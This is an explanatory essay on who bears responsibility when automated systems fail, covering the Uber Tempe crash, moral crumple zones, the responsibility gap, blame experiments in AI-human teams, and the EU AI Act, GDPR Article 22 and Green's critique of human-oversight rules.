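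Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor answered that she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

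### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring autopilots. They misread the many alarms and stalled the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes.

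Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose, so the technicians had no way of knowing. By the time the story reached the press, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the software. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a widely publicised accident. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police released video of Vasquez looking down, and the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault.

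Vasquez fits the definition only in part. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, she could see the road, had enough time to act and could have taken control by touching the brake. She also broke a rule that she knew. It was fair to hold her responsible for looking away, but much less fair that she alone was held criminally responsible, when Uber had designed a job that people do badly, removed her colleague and switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Someone who did wrong can still be a crumple zone if people stop looking for other wrongdoers once they have blamed that person.

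### The responsibility gap

An older worry is that nobody will deserve the blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that manufacturers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict how a machine that learns will behave, so they cannot fairly be held responsible for what it does. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is to blame.

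Tempe was not such a case, because Uber's engineers could have foreseen what might follow when they chose to discard an object's history, delay braking and rely on one driver. People regularly cross roads away from crosswalks, and Uber trained its drivers to expect it. But so many people had contributed to the death that each could blame another. The same is true of the Minab strike, for which the Pentagon had still not said who approved the target.

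A real gap in responsibility is more plausible when a carefully tested model misses a tumour for reasons nobody could have anticipated. Even then, a hospital that knows the software misses one cancer in ten can predict that it will miss some, though not whose, and can take responsibility for accepting that rate. Perhaps nobody acted badly, which would leave a gap in blame, but the hospital or manufacturer can still owe the patient an explanation and compensation.

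Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose designing systems to prevent gaps in responsibility. They build on two conditions from earlier philosophical work. Under "tracking", a system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in its situation. Under "tracing", at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and what is morally at stake. They add that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, Vasquez was responsible for watching the road, and the managers with authority over staffing and braking were responsible for those decisions.

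### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people tend to assign more responsibility to a person who works with an AI than to one who works with a colleague. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 online participants. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake. The first member was always human, and in some versions was the participant. The second was either an AI system or another employee. The story did not indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the first member.

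| Study and mistake | First team member | Score with an AI | Score with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified client finances | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: loans that clients could not repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
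| 4: discriminatory lending | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate, even when participants were judging themselves. In the second study, the seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Participants also saw the human as having more freedom to act than the AI, which statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point difference in scores. Neither how much of a mind they thought the AI had nor a feeling that AI threatened their own worth explained the effect.

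Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split of blame as the right answer because participants had no evidence against either teammate. But a person can question a result or refuse to sign it, so assigning her somewhat more than half may be a reasonable guess. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, and they tested only imagined loan decisions. Participants could also divide blame only between the two teammates, so they could not blame the bank that paired them or the company that sold the AI. The study therefore leaves out the comparison that mattered most in Tempe, between a worker and her employer.

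The results still give employers a reason to be careful. If workers readily blame themselves for a system's mistakes, some will not report its faults or contest a punishment. Elish also warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates oversight before anything goes wrong. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices and software for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage. Military systems such as Maven are exempt.

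Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The companies must enable the overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Cars have separate approval rules, so these duties would not have applied directly to Uber, but Vasquez's situation shows what each one involves.

| What overseers must be able to do | What Vasquez had |
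|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | About three weeks' training, but no alert as the software kept reclassifying Herzberg |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Instructions to keep her hands near the wheel; Uber added advanced training on distraction after the crash |
| Interpret the output correctly | A tablet that showed the route and the car's movement |
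| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Power to take over at any time |
| Stop the system safely | The brake, the steering wheel and a red knob |

Uber had fully supplied the last two, which are the easiest to build. Vasquez lacked help in recognising when to use them.

Article 14 sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. As at Karbala, the second check adds little if both reviewers rely on the same evidence, such as one blurred photograph.

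Article 26 applies to what the Act calls deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. They must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

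These duties make crumple zones harder to create. If an overseer had no training or no power to refuse, her employer has broken the law, and the logs may help her prove it. But neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An agency could give an official full authority to overrule a score but only 20 seconds to do it. A court might decide that this is not effective oversight, but until then the official would have to work that way.

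The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The new dates take effect only once the amendment is formally adopted and published in the EU's Official Journal, so an organisation that relies on them should check that it is in force.

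A separate 2024 EU directive on compensation treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive fills part of Matthias's gap by separating payment from blame, much as Swedish patient insurance already does for missed cancers.

### When a score counts as the decision

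Another European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

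An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities ruled this out in guidance from 2018, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. A case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, tested a subtler arrangement, in which one company calculates a credit score and another makes the decision.

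A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it outlined the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score, because it did not have the formula. Because the work was divided in this way, nobody could both explain the refusal to her and answer for it.

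On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in people's legal protection. It left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

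Under the ruling, how decisions are made in practice matters more than who formally makes them. If a score nearly always settles the outcome, having a person at the end of the process does not make it a human decision. It's less clear how often people must depart from a score before it no longer counts as the decision. Supervisors in Allegheny County, where the GDPR does not apply, overrode 21% of mandatory flags. Following the other 79% seems well short of "almost every time". But a high rate of agreement can also mean the software is good, so a court would need to look at how people reviewed the cases as well as how often they disagreed.

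### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind are based on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made two criticisms.

His first is that people cannot do what the policies require of them. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is, and explanations do not reliably help. Much of the evidence from centaur systems supports him, including the experiment in which people supervising coding agents left most of the silent defects in place. Telling an overseer to stay aware of automation bias, as Article 14 provides, does not give her a way to overcome that bias.

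Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that faces evidence of errors or bias can reply that a person makes the final decision. The rules give the public a false sense of security and let the agency and its supplier blame that person. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score from a secret formula at sentencing, as long as the score was not decisive and came with written warnings. The court did not require anyone to test whether judges could discount a faulty score.

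Defenders of oversight can answer that some people catch serious errors, as Allegheny County's screeners did with faulty scores. Their success suggests that oversight depends on conditions an employer can create, such as access to the original records, and Article 26 requires some of these conditions. An overseer can also hear a loan applicant's objections, which matters even if human review does not change the average error rate. Removing oversight rules would leave the flawed systems in place and give their makers less reason to build a way to stop the systems.

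This defence works where an overseer has independent evidence, time and the power to refuse. It is weak for a job like Vasquez's, where the employer relied on a kind of attention that decades of research had shown people cannot sustain.

Green's proposal separates the two situations. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for that decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The AI Act requires less. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to describe their oversight measures before first using certain high-risk systems, but an accurate description doesn't show that the oversight works.

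Such evidence need not be expensive. An agency could plant known errors in a trial, just as a software company can plant bugs in practice code. If staff corrected 60 out of 100 errors, the true correction rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%, and the public could debate whether that was enough for the decision. The trial would have to last long enough for staff to get bored, and they should not know which cases were tests.

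A fair objection is that nobody demands such proof of unaided officials, who also make mistakes. If an agency had to wait years for approval, people could suffer from errors that even a poorly supervised algorithm would have avoided. Agencies could reduce this problem by testing the existing procedure on the same cases and adopting the new one if it does better. Green wrote about governments, but the same approach would have suited Uber. Its cameras were already recording its drivers, so before removing the second person from the car, it could have measured how often a driver alone looked away from the road.
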